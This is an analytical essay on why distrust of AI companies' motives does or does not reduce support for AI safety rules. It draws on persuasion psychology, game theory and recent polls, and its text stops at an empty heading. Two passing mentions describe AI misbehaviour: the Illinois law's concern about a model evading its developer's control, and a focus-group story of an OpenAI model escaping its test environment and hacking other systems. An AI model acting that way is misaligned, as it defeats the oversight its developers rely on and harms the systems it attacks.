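# How suspicion of advocates' motives affects public acceptance of AI safety measures

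## Who argues for AI safety rules, and what they stand to gain

AI safety measures are rules and commitments meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The current dispute is mostly about measures for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An Illinois law of July 2026, for example, covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, or evading its developer's control.

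A safety advocate is anyone who publicly argues for AI safety measures, whether a company, an employee, a scientist, a charity or a politician. Unusually, some of the companies that would have to obey the rules are also asking for them, and they have a great deal of money at stake. Some listeners conclude that the companies' warnings are a sales pitch, or a way to shut out competitors. Whether that suspicion turns people against the rules depends partly on what they suspect and whom they suspect of it.

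### The measures

Most proposals combine some of the following, which run roughly from mild to severe:

- A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if so.
- An incident report tells a public authority that something has gone seriously wrong. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to file one.
- In a pre-release test, the government or an outside evaluator looks for dangerous abilities before the public can use a model.
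- In an audit, an outside party checks the developer's conduct, usually against the developer's own framework.
- Under a licensing system, a developer needs approval before it may release a model.
- A limit on pace caps how fast a developer may increase its models' abilities, or the inputs (computing power, for instance) that go into developing them.

As of December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, and only Illinois also requires yearly audits. Licences, compulsory federal tests and limits on the pace of AI development exist only in the bills and drafts in Congress compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

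Some AI safety measures are voluntary commitments, which go further than proposals but are not law. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if developers choose to take part (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September, and in December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are also voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

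Officials can restrict a company without a new statute. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). So a company that asks Congress for a law is not necessarily asking for more control than it is already subject to.

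### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

A speaker has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain if listeners believe them, whether or not the gain shapes what they say. A roofer who recommends a new roof has a conflict of interest even when the old roof leaks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This is some evidence that he is sincere, but he still has a conflict of interest because he runs a company whose fortunes now depend on the rules that governments write.

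Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry bends rules or regulators to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a similar definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and add that industry participation is an important part of making policy. An agency that never spoke to AI companies would understand little of what it regulated. The presence of company lobbyists is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own, and identifying capture requires examining what the resulting rule does and whom it benefits.

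The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to AI, together with Mancur Olson's point about who bothers to organise. If a rule would earn one company $100 million a year and cost each of 100 million people a dollar, the company will pay lobbyists to get it, and almost nobody will organise against it to save a dollar. Regulators also rely on the industry for technical knowledge, which is a bigger problem when the technology changes quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require bribery, and that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage without seeking any new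 barrier against competitors.

Capture can produce rules that are too strict or too weak. An established company may favor strict rules because the fixed cost of compliance weighs more on a small newcomer. It may also favor a weak law if that takes the place of a strong one. People who worry about capture therefore disagree about whether there should be more regulation or less. Dickinson expects AI statutes to entrench the biggest technology companies, and would rely mostly on the existing general law of contract, fraud and injury. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), who catalogued the ways AI companies influence policy, found that the most common narratives behind capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it is against the national interest. They call the situation an emergency and want the public to resist the companies.

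### The advocates and their interests

Frontier developers attract the most accusations, some of which conflict. The best known is that they want fewer rivals. Costly rules may keep newcomers out, and a ban on one practice may hurt a specific competitor. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially contentious because they undercut companies that sell access to closed ones. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. It also denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models.

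Warnings may also attract investors, who may conclude that if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, only a few companies can build it safely and those are the ones to fund. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* presents this interpretation and quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who attributed the chief executives' bleak talk to fundraising, self-justification and probably some ego. The article also raises the possibility that the executives mean what they say. The fundraising motive is plausible, but fear can also put off customers and encourage voters to demand regulation.

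A third suspicion is that a company asks for a rule to avoid a tougher one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal from members of the House. Hashim thought Anthropic’s bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. That worry is at least coherent, because officials had been holding models back under existing powers.

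The anger over Anthropic's leaked draft bill came from people who want regulation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported safety advocates' fury and the company's promise of changes, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company used to being the safety-minded one and now on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft merely turned months-old proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply but argues that lawmakers take a circulated bill as a statement of what the company is asking for.

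Employees of these companies often own shares or options in them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers include company founders and chief scientists, so their wealth varies widely. It is hard to say whether a slowdown would benefit them financially. Their shares would lose value if it cut growth, but might gain value if it froze the field with their own employer ahead. The signers say that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, which could be true whatever they own.

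Alarm about AI can help charities and campaign groups raise the donations they need, and it can help their funders gain the influence they may want over an important technology. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined others in a letter urging the Senate to pass binding safety standards. Some signers, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, are funded to work on AI danger. Others, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, have many other causes to raise money for, so it is harder to argue that all the signers share a financial motive.

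Academics compete for grants and attention, and a field that studies a danger tends to grow when people fear the danger. Some researchers may also hope for a job in the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls AI safety a very small world and imagines an outside evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and the same skills as the staff, but gets a fifth of their pay and eventually applies to work there. Hoping for a job would make an evaluator gentler on the company, while people who accuse researchers of exaggerating usually have the opposite bias in mind.

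Politicians want votes and campaign money, and one who believes a rule is popular has a reason to back it regardless of its merits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's newsletter has run pieces by members of both parties on how to win with AI in 2028. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, argues that her party cannot wait until then to deliver the protections voters want. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, recommends safeguards that still let America move fast.

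Lists of who stands to gain from AI safety rules rarely include people whose fields AI may threaten. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* names education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established interests at risk. People in these fields might support limits on AI to protect their incomes while talking about safety.

### The opponents' interests

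The same questions apply to people who argue against the rules. Investors in AI companies profit from fast growth, which safety rules could slow. Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, complained that AI chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Sacks may have been right, but he also had an investor's reasons to object.

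Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that Americans' low trust in AI contributes to an innovation gap that China is winning. This is an argument about national strength, and it also suits Nvidia, because chipmakers sell more when developers race each other. Huang also has a separate credibility problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, members of Congress from both parties attacked him at hearings in December 2026 over the diversion of chips to China, which he denied knowing about.

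Rival developers have commercial reasons to oppose safety rules. A limit on the pace of development could keep a trailing company from catching up, and a company that gives its models away may fear mandatory tests before release. The industry is also divided. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) records that when Illinois considered compulsory audits, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

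This side also gives money to politicians. The news site Common Dreams, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that technology companies that had given heavily to Trump were hurrying to donate to Democrats before the 2026 midterms because they feared subpoenas. If people discounted everyone with something to gain, they would have few speakers left to listen to.

### Three things a listener may doubt

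Distrust of people who argue for AI safety rules can take several forms, including doubt that the danger is real. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Tobacco companies played down a present danger, whereas AI companies, on Kayser-Bril's account, flood the debate with possible future ones. Even if that is a fair description, a company can exploit a true warning, so the danger still needs to be assessed on other evidence.

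A listener may also accept the danger but doubt that a particular rule would reduce it. One could settle most of the argument over compulsory audits in Illinois, for example, without knowing anyone's motives. Trade groups there argued that the audits were premature because certified auditors, agreed methods and settled safety standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern answers that the audits start only in 2028, which leaves time to put all three in place. But it concedes that the audit is modest, because it tests only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate.

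The remaining doubt is whether the speaker should help write the rule. Karpf's essay, a reply to Amodei's call for slower development, shows that someone can hold this doubt without the other two. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, and calls the status quo a recipe for the worst outcomes. Karpf also believes that Amodei is sincere, and describes outside evaluation, a common regime for AI developers and coordination with China as "potentially good ideas". But Karpf opposes letting Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, shape rules that would all benefit Anthropic. Karpf holds this view even if the company's leaders mean well, because commercial ambition will distort their good intentions.

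Karpf agrees with the second point only if the government requires AI companies to admit evaluators, as it requires banks to admit supervisors. Without that requirement, Karpf expects AI evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. The complaint about who writes the rule therefore leads to a demand for a stricter one.

Others hold the same position. The signers of the ARI letter tell senators that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks, and they ask for compulsory standards and independent audits, set by the government because the companies "cannot be trusted" to set them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A critic named Branch, quoted by Common Dreams,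 argues that if the threat the companies warn about justifies urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules on the companies creating it. For people like these, distrust of AI companies is a reason to want more regulation, and a pollster who asked them only whether they trusted the companies could easily mistake them for opponents of it.

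## Theory: when a speaker's motive should change what we believe

Motive attribution is a listener's judgement of why a speaker says something, such as out of concern or for profit or power. Psychologists have tested how people use that judgement, while economists and philosophers have asked how they should use it. In most of this work, a self-interested speaker persuades listeners less but does not lead them to believe the opposite. The exceptions depend on what the listener thinks the speaker stands to gain.

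### What listeners do with a suspect source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles on then-controversial topics, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Each article had a version for and a version against, and each version appeared under two different names. The submarine article ended with the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and that of Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, for others. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had said the same of Pravda.

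Right after the reading, students' opinions had moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases (moves towards it minus moves away) when the source was trusted, and in a net 6.6% when it was distrusted. Hovland and Weiss described the reaction to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Students learned as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, perhaps partly because the source was named at the end.

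Four weeks later the gap had closed, with the net change down to about 12% for trusted sources and up to about 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call the delayed gain for distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source. They did not expect this to happen where people think of the speaker as soon as they think of the issue. AI safety rules may be such a case, since news about them often features the same few companies.

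The experiment has limits as evidence about motives. Only 61 of the 223 students attended all three sessions, and the sources differed in competence as well as honesty. On the future of cinemas, for example, the trusted source was Fortune magazine and the distrusted one was a film gossip columnist, who was slightly more persuasive. Every article had a source, so the experiment cannot show whether distrusted sources reduced persuasion or trusted ones increased it. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), Chanthika Pornpitakpan's review of five decades of such research, concludes that credible sources generally persuade more, although in some conditions high credibility is a liability.

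Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams came closer to isolating the effect of motive in 1966. Their participants read an interview with either a career criminal or a respected public official, who argued for either tougher or more lenient courts. When the criminal argued for leniency, he had no effect or even moved opinion slightly against it. When he argued for tougher courts, he persuaded people about as well as the official did. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate that people put more trust in speakers who have nothing to gain.

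Before listeners can use an AI company's motives to judge what it says, they have to agree on what self-interest would lead it to say. A criminal's interests in court are obvious, but a chief executive who warns that AI is dangerous could be driving away customers or attracting investors. Listeners who think the warning drives away customers will take it as an admission against the company's interest, while those who think it attracts investors will take it as a sales pitch.

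### Sincere but one-sided

A speaker can mislead without lying, so in a 1978 experiment Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two suspicions a listener might have. Reporting bias is the belief that the speaker knows the truth but is unwilling to tell it, and knowledge bias is the belief that the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view of the facts.

In the experiment described in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the choice so evenly that participants started out neutral. Everyone then read a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who argued for protecting the river. The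 researchers varied the lawyer's background (industry or environmental groups) and the audience (company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism).

A lawyer with an environmental background seemed sincere but biased to participants, and persuaded them less than one who had worked with industry. A lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere, and also persuaded participants less. Wood explains both results by arguing that listeners look for the cause of a statement. If the speaker's past or audience is enough to explain it, they give less weight to the possibility that the facts support it. If the speaker's past and audience would have predicted the opposite statement, they conclude that the facts must strongly support it.

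The two suspicions call for different answers. Amodei's early work on AI risk is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks he is making the danger up. It does not answer someone who suspects knowledge bias, and may even strengthen that suspicion, because a person who has spent a decade among others worried about AI has had plenty of time to acquire a one-sided view.

Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* that earlier researchers tended to confuse bias with untrustworthiness. In one of their experiments, described in Science 2.0's *Fake News Or Just Bias Different From Our Own*, a man named Roger recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. Participants who learned that he had once worked there found the recommendation less credible, even though they still considered him honest, expert and likeable. Wallace points out that an honest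 but biased source is at least useful for understanding one side of an issue, whereas an untrustworthy source may never be much use. By that standard, a lawmaker could learn something from an honest safety researcher with strong views but should be much more wary of a lobbyist who is willing to lie.

The 1951 experiment could not test whether a predictable speaker does worse than an unknown one, but Wood cites a 1968 study by Gary Koeske and William Crano that did. In it, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. This is one old study, and other experiments of the period did not always produce the predicted effects. If the result holds, though, much of the difference between predictable and surprising speakers in these experiments comes from the extra belief that people give to surprising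 ones.

Wood suggested that even a surprising speaker may not persuade listeners who strongly disagree with a statement, because they may refuse to believe that facts led anyone to make it and will find some bias to explain it. Wood designed a further experiment to test this, in which a student took either a moderate or an extreme position on pornography on campus, and that position did or did not fit his earlier views on free speech. If the hypothesis applies to AI, someone who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd will look for a hidden motive when a surprising person warns of one, rather than change their mind.

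### Noticing that someone is trying to persuade

People do not always think about a speaker's motives. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that consumers gradually develop beliefs about what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and use those beliefs when they notice an attempt at persuasion. Noticing the attempt can change how they interpret the message. For example, readers may treat a company's long report on the dangers of its own product as information until they decide that it is an advertisement for how powerful the product is.

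In the Friestad and Wright model, people also use this knowledge to form separate opinions of the product and the seller. Someone who spots a sales tactic may think less of the salesperson and still buy the car. By analogy, a voter could lose respect for an AI company over its lobbying and still want the rule it lobbied for.

Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people think about motives depends on how easily a motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of study notes, summarises their work alongside the 1994 model. If the same holds in politics, a busy voter will not work out alone that a safety rule might protect large companies from small ones, but may well think of it after an opponent has said so a few times. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes how the concept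 of persuasion knowledge has spread from consumer psychology into advertising and many other fields.

None of this shows that people discount a speaker's claims by the right amount. The later experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest are relevant, but we need some idea of that amount to judge them.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. The standard model comes from a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In one version, an adviser knows how serious a danger is and a legislator does not. Seriousness is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. The legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger is serious, and the adviser wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than that.

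In this situation the adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the legislator took reports at face value, an adviser who knew that the danger was 0.4 would report 0.5 in order to get the stricter rule, and a legislator who foresaw this would stop taking the reports at face value. But a vaguer message can survive:

- If the adviser calls the danger small, the legislator takes this to mean anything below 0.3 and sets the rule at 0.15.
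- If the adviser calls it large, the legislator takes this to mean anything above 0.3 and sets the rule at 0.65.

An adviser who knows that the danger is 0.3 would want a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from the mild rule and the strict one. The adviser prefers the mild rule when the danger is below 0.3 and the strict rule when it is above, so there is no reason to lie. The legislator learns something, though much less than the adviser knows. As the gap between what the two want grows, the message becomes less useful, and once the gap reaches 0.25 the legislator may as well ignore the adviser.

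The gap in the model could come from the profit a company would make by shutting out rivals, or from a charity's sincere belief that legislators care too little about future generations. Colo and Pommey (2026) argue in *Communication Failure* that strategic problems of this general kind might explain why years of scientific reports on climate change have not made people sufficiently aware of the risk. In their model, people contribute to a public bad, such as pollution. Each polluter bears only a small part of the harm, so an adviser who cares about everyone wants polluters to cut back more than they want to. The polluters therefore have reason to suspect exaggeration, even if the adviser earns nothing from it. Someone who warns AI developers in a race with one another is in much the same position as this adviser.

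A biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Randall Calvert showed this in 1985 for a decision-maker who has to choose between two options and leans towards one. An adviser who leans the same way will usually recommend the option that the decision-maker would have chosen anyway. On the rare occasions when the adviser recommends the other option, the evidence for it must be strong enough to overcome the adviser's own preference, so the decision-maker has good reason to switch. A senator who dislikes regulation might therefore learn more from an adviser who also dislikes it than from a neutral one, provided that the senator knows which way the adviser leans.

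### Paying to be believed

Speakers can also back their words with a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere speaker would lose more than they gained by it. Suppose a company would gain $50 million in goodwill if people believed it cared about safety. Preventing harm by delaying a risky product is also worth $40 million to a sincere company, but nothing to an insincere one.

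Both companies will delay if it costs $30 million, and neither will if it costs $100 million. The public can tell them apart only if the delay costs between $50 million and $90 million, because then the sincere company will delay and the insincere one will not. To judge a sacrifice, a listener therefore needs to know both its size and what the company gets in return. A company about to sell shares to the public may gain so much from a reputation for responsibility that even an expensive gesture is weak evidence of sincerity.

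A company's endorsement of a burdensome bill is a costly signal if it makes the bill more likely to pass, because the company then risks bearing that burden. Endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing carries no such risk.

### A worked example

Suppose that a listener thinks a proposed rule is as likely to be needed as not. "Needed" here means that the public would be better off with the rule than with whatever would happen without it. A firm then endorses the rule. How far the listener should change their mind follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

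odds after the endorsement = odds before × (chance that the firm endorses a needed rule ÷ chance that it endorses an unneeded one)

A hypothetical firm would profit from a safety rule, and would endorse it with probability 0.8 if the rule is needed and 0.7 if it is not. A listener who starts with even odds that the rule is needed should, after hearing the endorsement, move to odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. That raises the probability that the rule is needed only from 0.5 to about 0.53.

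Now suppose that the rule would hurt the firm, as tougher courts would hurt the criminal who asks for them. The firm would endorse the rule with probability 0.3 if the need is real and only 0.03 if it is not. If the firm does endorse it, the odds that the need is real rise to 10 to 1, and the probability to 0.91.

A third firm endorses weak rules mainly to prevent strong ones. It endorses with probability 0.4 if the rule is needed and 0.6 if it is not, so its endorsement lowers the odds that the rule is needed to two thirds, a probability of 0.40. The table also includes a firm that endorses at the same rate whether or not the rule is needed, and shows what the listener should believe if each firm stays silent instead. All the figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

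| The firm | Chance it endorses a needed rule | Chance it endorses an unneeded rule | Belief after an endorsement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses at the same rate regardless | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Would profit from the rule | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Would lose from the rule | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Prefers weak rules that forestall strong ones | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

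A firm's self-interest normally makes its endorsement of a rule uninformative, because the firm would have endorsed the rule whether it was good or bad. An uninformative endorsement is not evidence against the rule. If a roofer recommends a new roof to every customer, a customer learns nothing about their roof from the recommendation, and would be wrong to conclude from it that the roof is sound. An endorsement counts against a rule only if the firm is more likely to give it when the rule is bad. Self-interest has that effect only if bad rules are more profitable for the firm than good ones.

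A speaker's interests sometimes conflict with the listener's. A criminal wants lenient courts while most people want safety, which may be why the criminal's plea for leniency moved some readers slightly the other way. A firm that wants a weak rule in place of a strong one has a similar conflict with the public. Even then, the conflict is a reason to doubt the weak rule, not the danger or the case for regulation. The critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill wanted a stronger one, which is a sensible response for anyone who shares their view of the company's motive.

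Listeners rarely know whether a rule would help or hurt the firm endorsing it. If they think the two are equally likely, combining the second and third rows of the table gives a belief of 0.60 after an endorsement, well below 0.91. Much of the argument over AI companies' motives is about which case applies. A company that says a rule would cost it money wants to be believed as a reluctant witness, and critics dispute this by saying that the rule would cost smaller rivals more and so could still benefit the company.

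The listener's starting point also matters. Someone who was 80% sure that a rule was needed would still be 73% sure after an endorsement from the firm that prefers weak rules, so this kind of suspicion can weaken a supporter's confidence without turning them into an opponent. Someone who began at only 20% should rise to 71% after an endorsement from a firm that the rule would hurt.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

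Stigler's 1971 paper on regulatory capture gives listeners a reason to expect self-interest behind any rule that an industry supports. Stigler argued that an industry may want the state to provide direct subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, influence products that compete with or complement its own, and fix prices. He also examined the weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s for trucks, which competed with railways. The limits tended to be looser where farms had more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

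Stigler's theory gives us reason to think that a rule an industry wants is more likely to benefit that industry, but it doesn't by itself show that the rule harms everyone else. A railway might want a weight limit on trucks to hold back its competitors, and the limit could still protect a road that heavy trucks really were destroying.

The economist Bruce Yandle described such overlaps in a 1983 article, with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the laws because legal shops had to close. The Baptists made the moral case in public, so the bootleggers did not need to, and politicians could please both groups by supporting the laws.

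People often use the story of the bootleggers and Baptists to accuse someone of being a bootlegger, but it does not settle whether a rule is good. Bootleggers would have wanted the Sunday ban whether or not drinking did any harm, so their support, like that of the firm that always endorses, is no evidence either way. The Baptists were sincere, but that did not make them right. To judge the ban, someone would have had to find out whether people drank less on Sundays and what happened when they bought from bootleggers instead.

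The groups' interests also differ over the details. A Baptist, unlike a bootlegger, would want the police to pursue illegal sellers. Similarly, an AI company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to exempt small developers whose models are too weak to be dangerous, while someone concerned only with the danger could readily accept the exemption. The text of a bill can therefore be better evidence of whose interests it serves than the list of its supporters. It is not conclusive, since sincere people write bad exemptions and self-interested people accept good ones to get a bill passed.

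Yandle's two groups consist of different people, but the head of an AI company may belong to both. Karpf in effect treats Amodei this way. Such a person can have both sincere and financial reasons to support the same rule for years, and may not know which they would put first if they had to choose.

### When attacking a motive is a fallacy

Trying to rebut a claim by pointing to the speaker's interests is called a circumstantial ad hominem, and logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Yet courts let lawyers ask whether a witness has been paid, and David Hume wrote in 1748 that one common reason to suspect witnesses is that they have an interest in what they affirm.

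Both positions make sense once we separate testimony from argument. Listeners accept testimony, if at all, on the speaker's word, whereas they can check the reasons in an argument for themselves. A speaker's motive matters for testimony because it affects how likely they were to say the same thing if it were false, and we need that probability to update our beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The motive doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or whether a fact that anyone can look up is true.

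In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), Jeremy Bentham criticized politicians who opposed legislation by attributing bad motives to the people who proposed it. He considered this one of the weakest forms of distrust, since motives are hidden and it would be absurd to reject a beneficial measure because of its proposer's motives.

The AI dispute includes both claims that rest on the speaker's word and claims that others can check. A company's claim that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack is testimony if no outsider has tested the model, and it is fair to ask what the company gains from making it. If the company lets independent testers repeat the result, its motive matters much less. The trade groups in Illinois had an obvious interest in saying that certified AI auditors did not yet exist, but anyone who doubted them could check whether there were any.

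Promises are like testimony, because nobody can check today what a company will do next year. So a critic commits no fallacy by citing a company's motives as a reason to doubt its voluntary commitments, or to object to a rule that leaves important decisions to its discretion. Those motives are a weaker reason to object to a rule that an independent agency could enforce whatever the company wanted.

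Motives still matter somewhat when every argument can be checked, because speakers choose which arguments to make. A company might publish ten accurate test results and leave out an eleventh. Suspicion of the company's motives does not make the ten results false, but it is a good reason to ask about the eleventh, and to think worse of the company if it could easily publish that result and will not. It is also a reason to hear from the other side before deciding.

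Most people have little time to check arguments, and they try harder when they care more. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message with either six arguments or two, from a speaker who was either likeable or not. Students who expected to discuss the topic afterwards changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to them. Likeability had more effect on students who expected to discuss something else. This is only indirect evidence about motives, since a likeable speaker may not be disinterested, but it suggests that suspicion will matter most to people who are paying the least attention.

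Someone who cannot judge the details of a bill can reasonably rely on the speaker. A source cue is information about who backs a message or policy, used as a shortcut for judging it. Arthur Lupia's study of California voters examined how well such shortcuts work. This shortcut works best when a listener can find backers whose interests differ from the company's and who have checked the argument themselves.

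## Polls: distrust of AI companies alongside strong support for rules

Most Americans support AI safety rules even though they distrust the people who run AI companies, who are the rules' best-known backers. A voter who judged the rules only by those backers would probably reject them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on September 30, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in those leaders. Yet 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. Since only 14% did not support the standards, at least 60% of adults must have both distrusted the leaders and supported the requirement.

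So distrust of AI companies does not turn most people against regulating them. It could still increase support for rules, reduce it, or have no effect.

### What people think AI companies want

From May 13 to 15, 2026, CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,064 adults what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Respondents answered yes or no to each of four aims. Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 78% said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% said the companies wanted to make tasks easier for people.

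Respondents could attribute both good and bad motives to companies, and about half of the sample must have said yes to both power and science. Party made only a modest difference. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a desire for power (83% to 75%), and Republicans were more likely to see a desire for scientific progress (79% to 70%). However, the question was about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it or ask for regulation. Someone who thinks a company wants power might expect it to seek rules that shut out its rivals, or to oppose every proposed rule.

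Politico commissioned a poll that did ask about the warnings. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, just after Amodei had called for slower development and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed him. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter took neither view.

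*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) called the sceptics a loud minority and concluded that the public mostly believes what AI leaders say. The poll supports the first point, at least for sceptics who dismiss the warnings as marketing. It does not cover the suspicion that companies want to shut out competitors, and people who suspect this may well think the warnings are sincere.

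People can also think someone is sincere without trusting them. If half of Americans think AI leaders believe their own warnings and 74% have little or no trust in those leaders, then at least about a quarter must hold both opinions. The figure is rough because it combines two polls taken about two weeks apart, but it suggests that Karpf's position (Amodei means what he says and should still not shape the rules) is not unusual. Some people also fear AI without being convinced that its makers do. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, more than the share who thought the leaders' warnings were sincere.

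Broad questions about trust are harder to interpret. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from November, asked about the leaders of major AI companies. A person could rate them low for being dishonest, biased or bad at their jobs. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports a Pew Research Center question that comes closer to motive. It asked how confident people were that the leaders of technology companies in general, not just AI companies, will act in the public's best interests.

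In April 2026 YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 members of its panel what they would say to the heads of the biggest AI companies, and 32% brought up corporate responsibility and trust. All the participants were volunteers, so the percentage does not describe the country. One woman wanted strict government and global regulation with no company involvement, because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits".

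Participants in focus groups run by a research firm in July and August 2026 supported AI rules whether or not they feared an AI catastrophe. In the first round, conservative and liberal men and women heard that they should worry about one because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Participants nevertheless supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis.

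For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found the danger much more plausible. The firm also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the result doesn't establish that an event persuades people better than a speaker with a stake in the issue. A few focus groups also cannot represent the country.

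### How far support depends on the question

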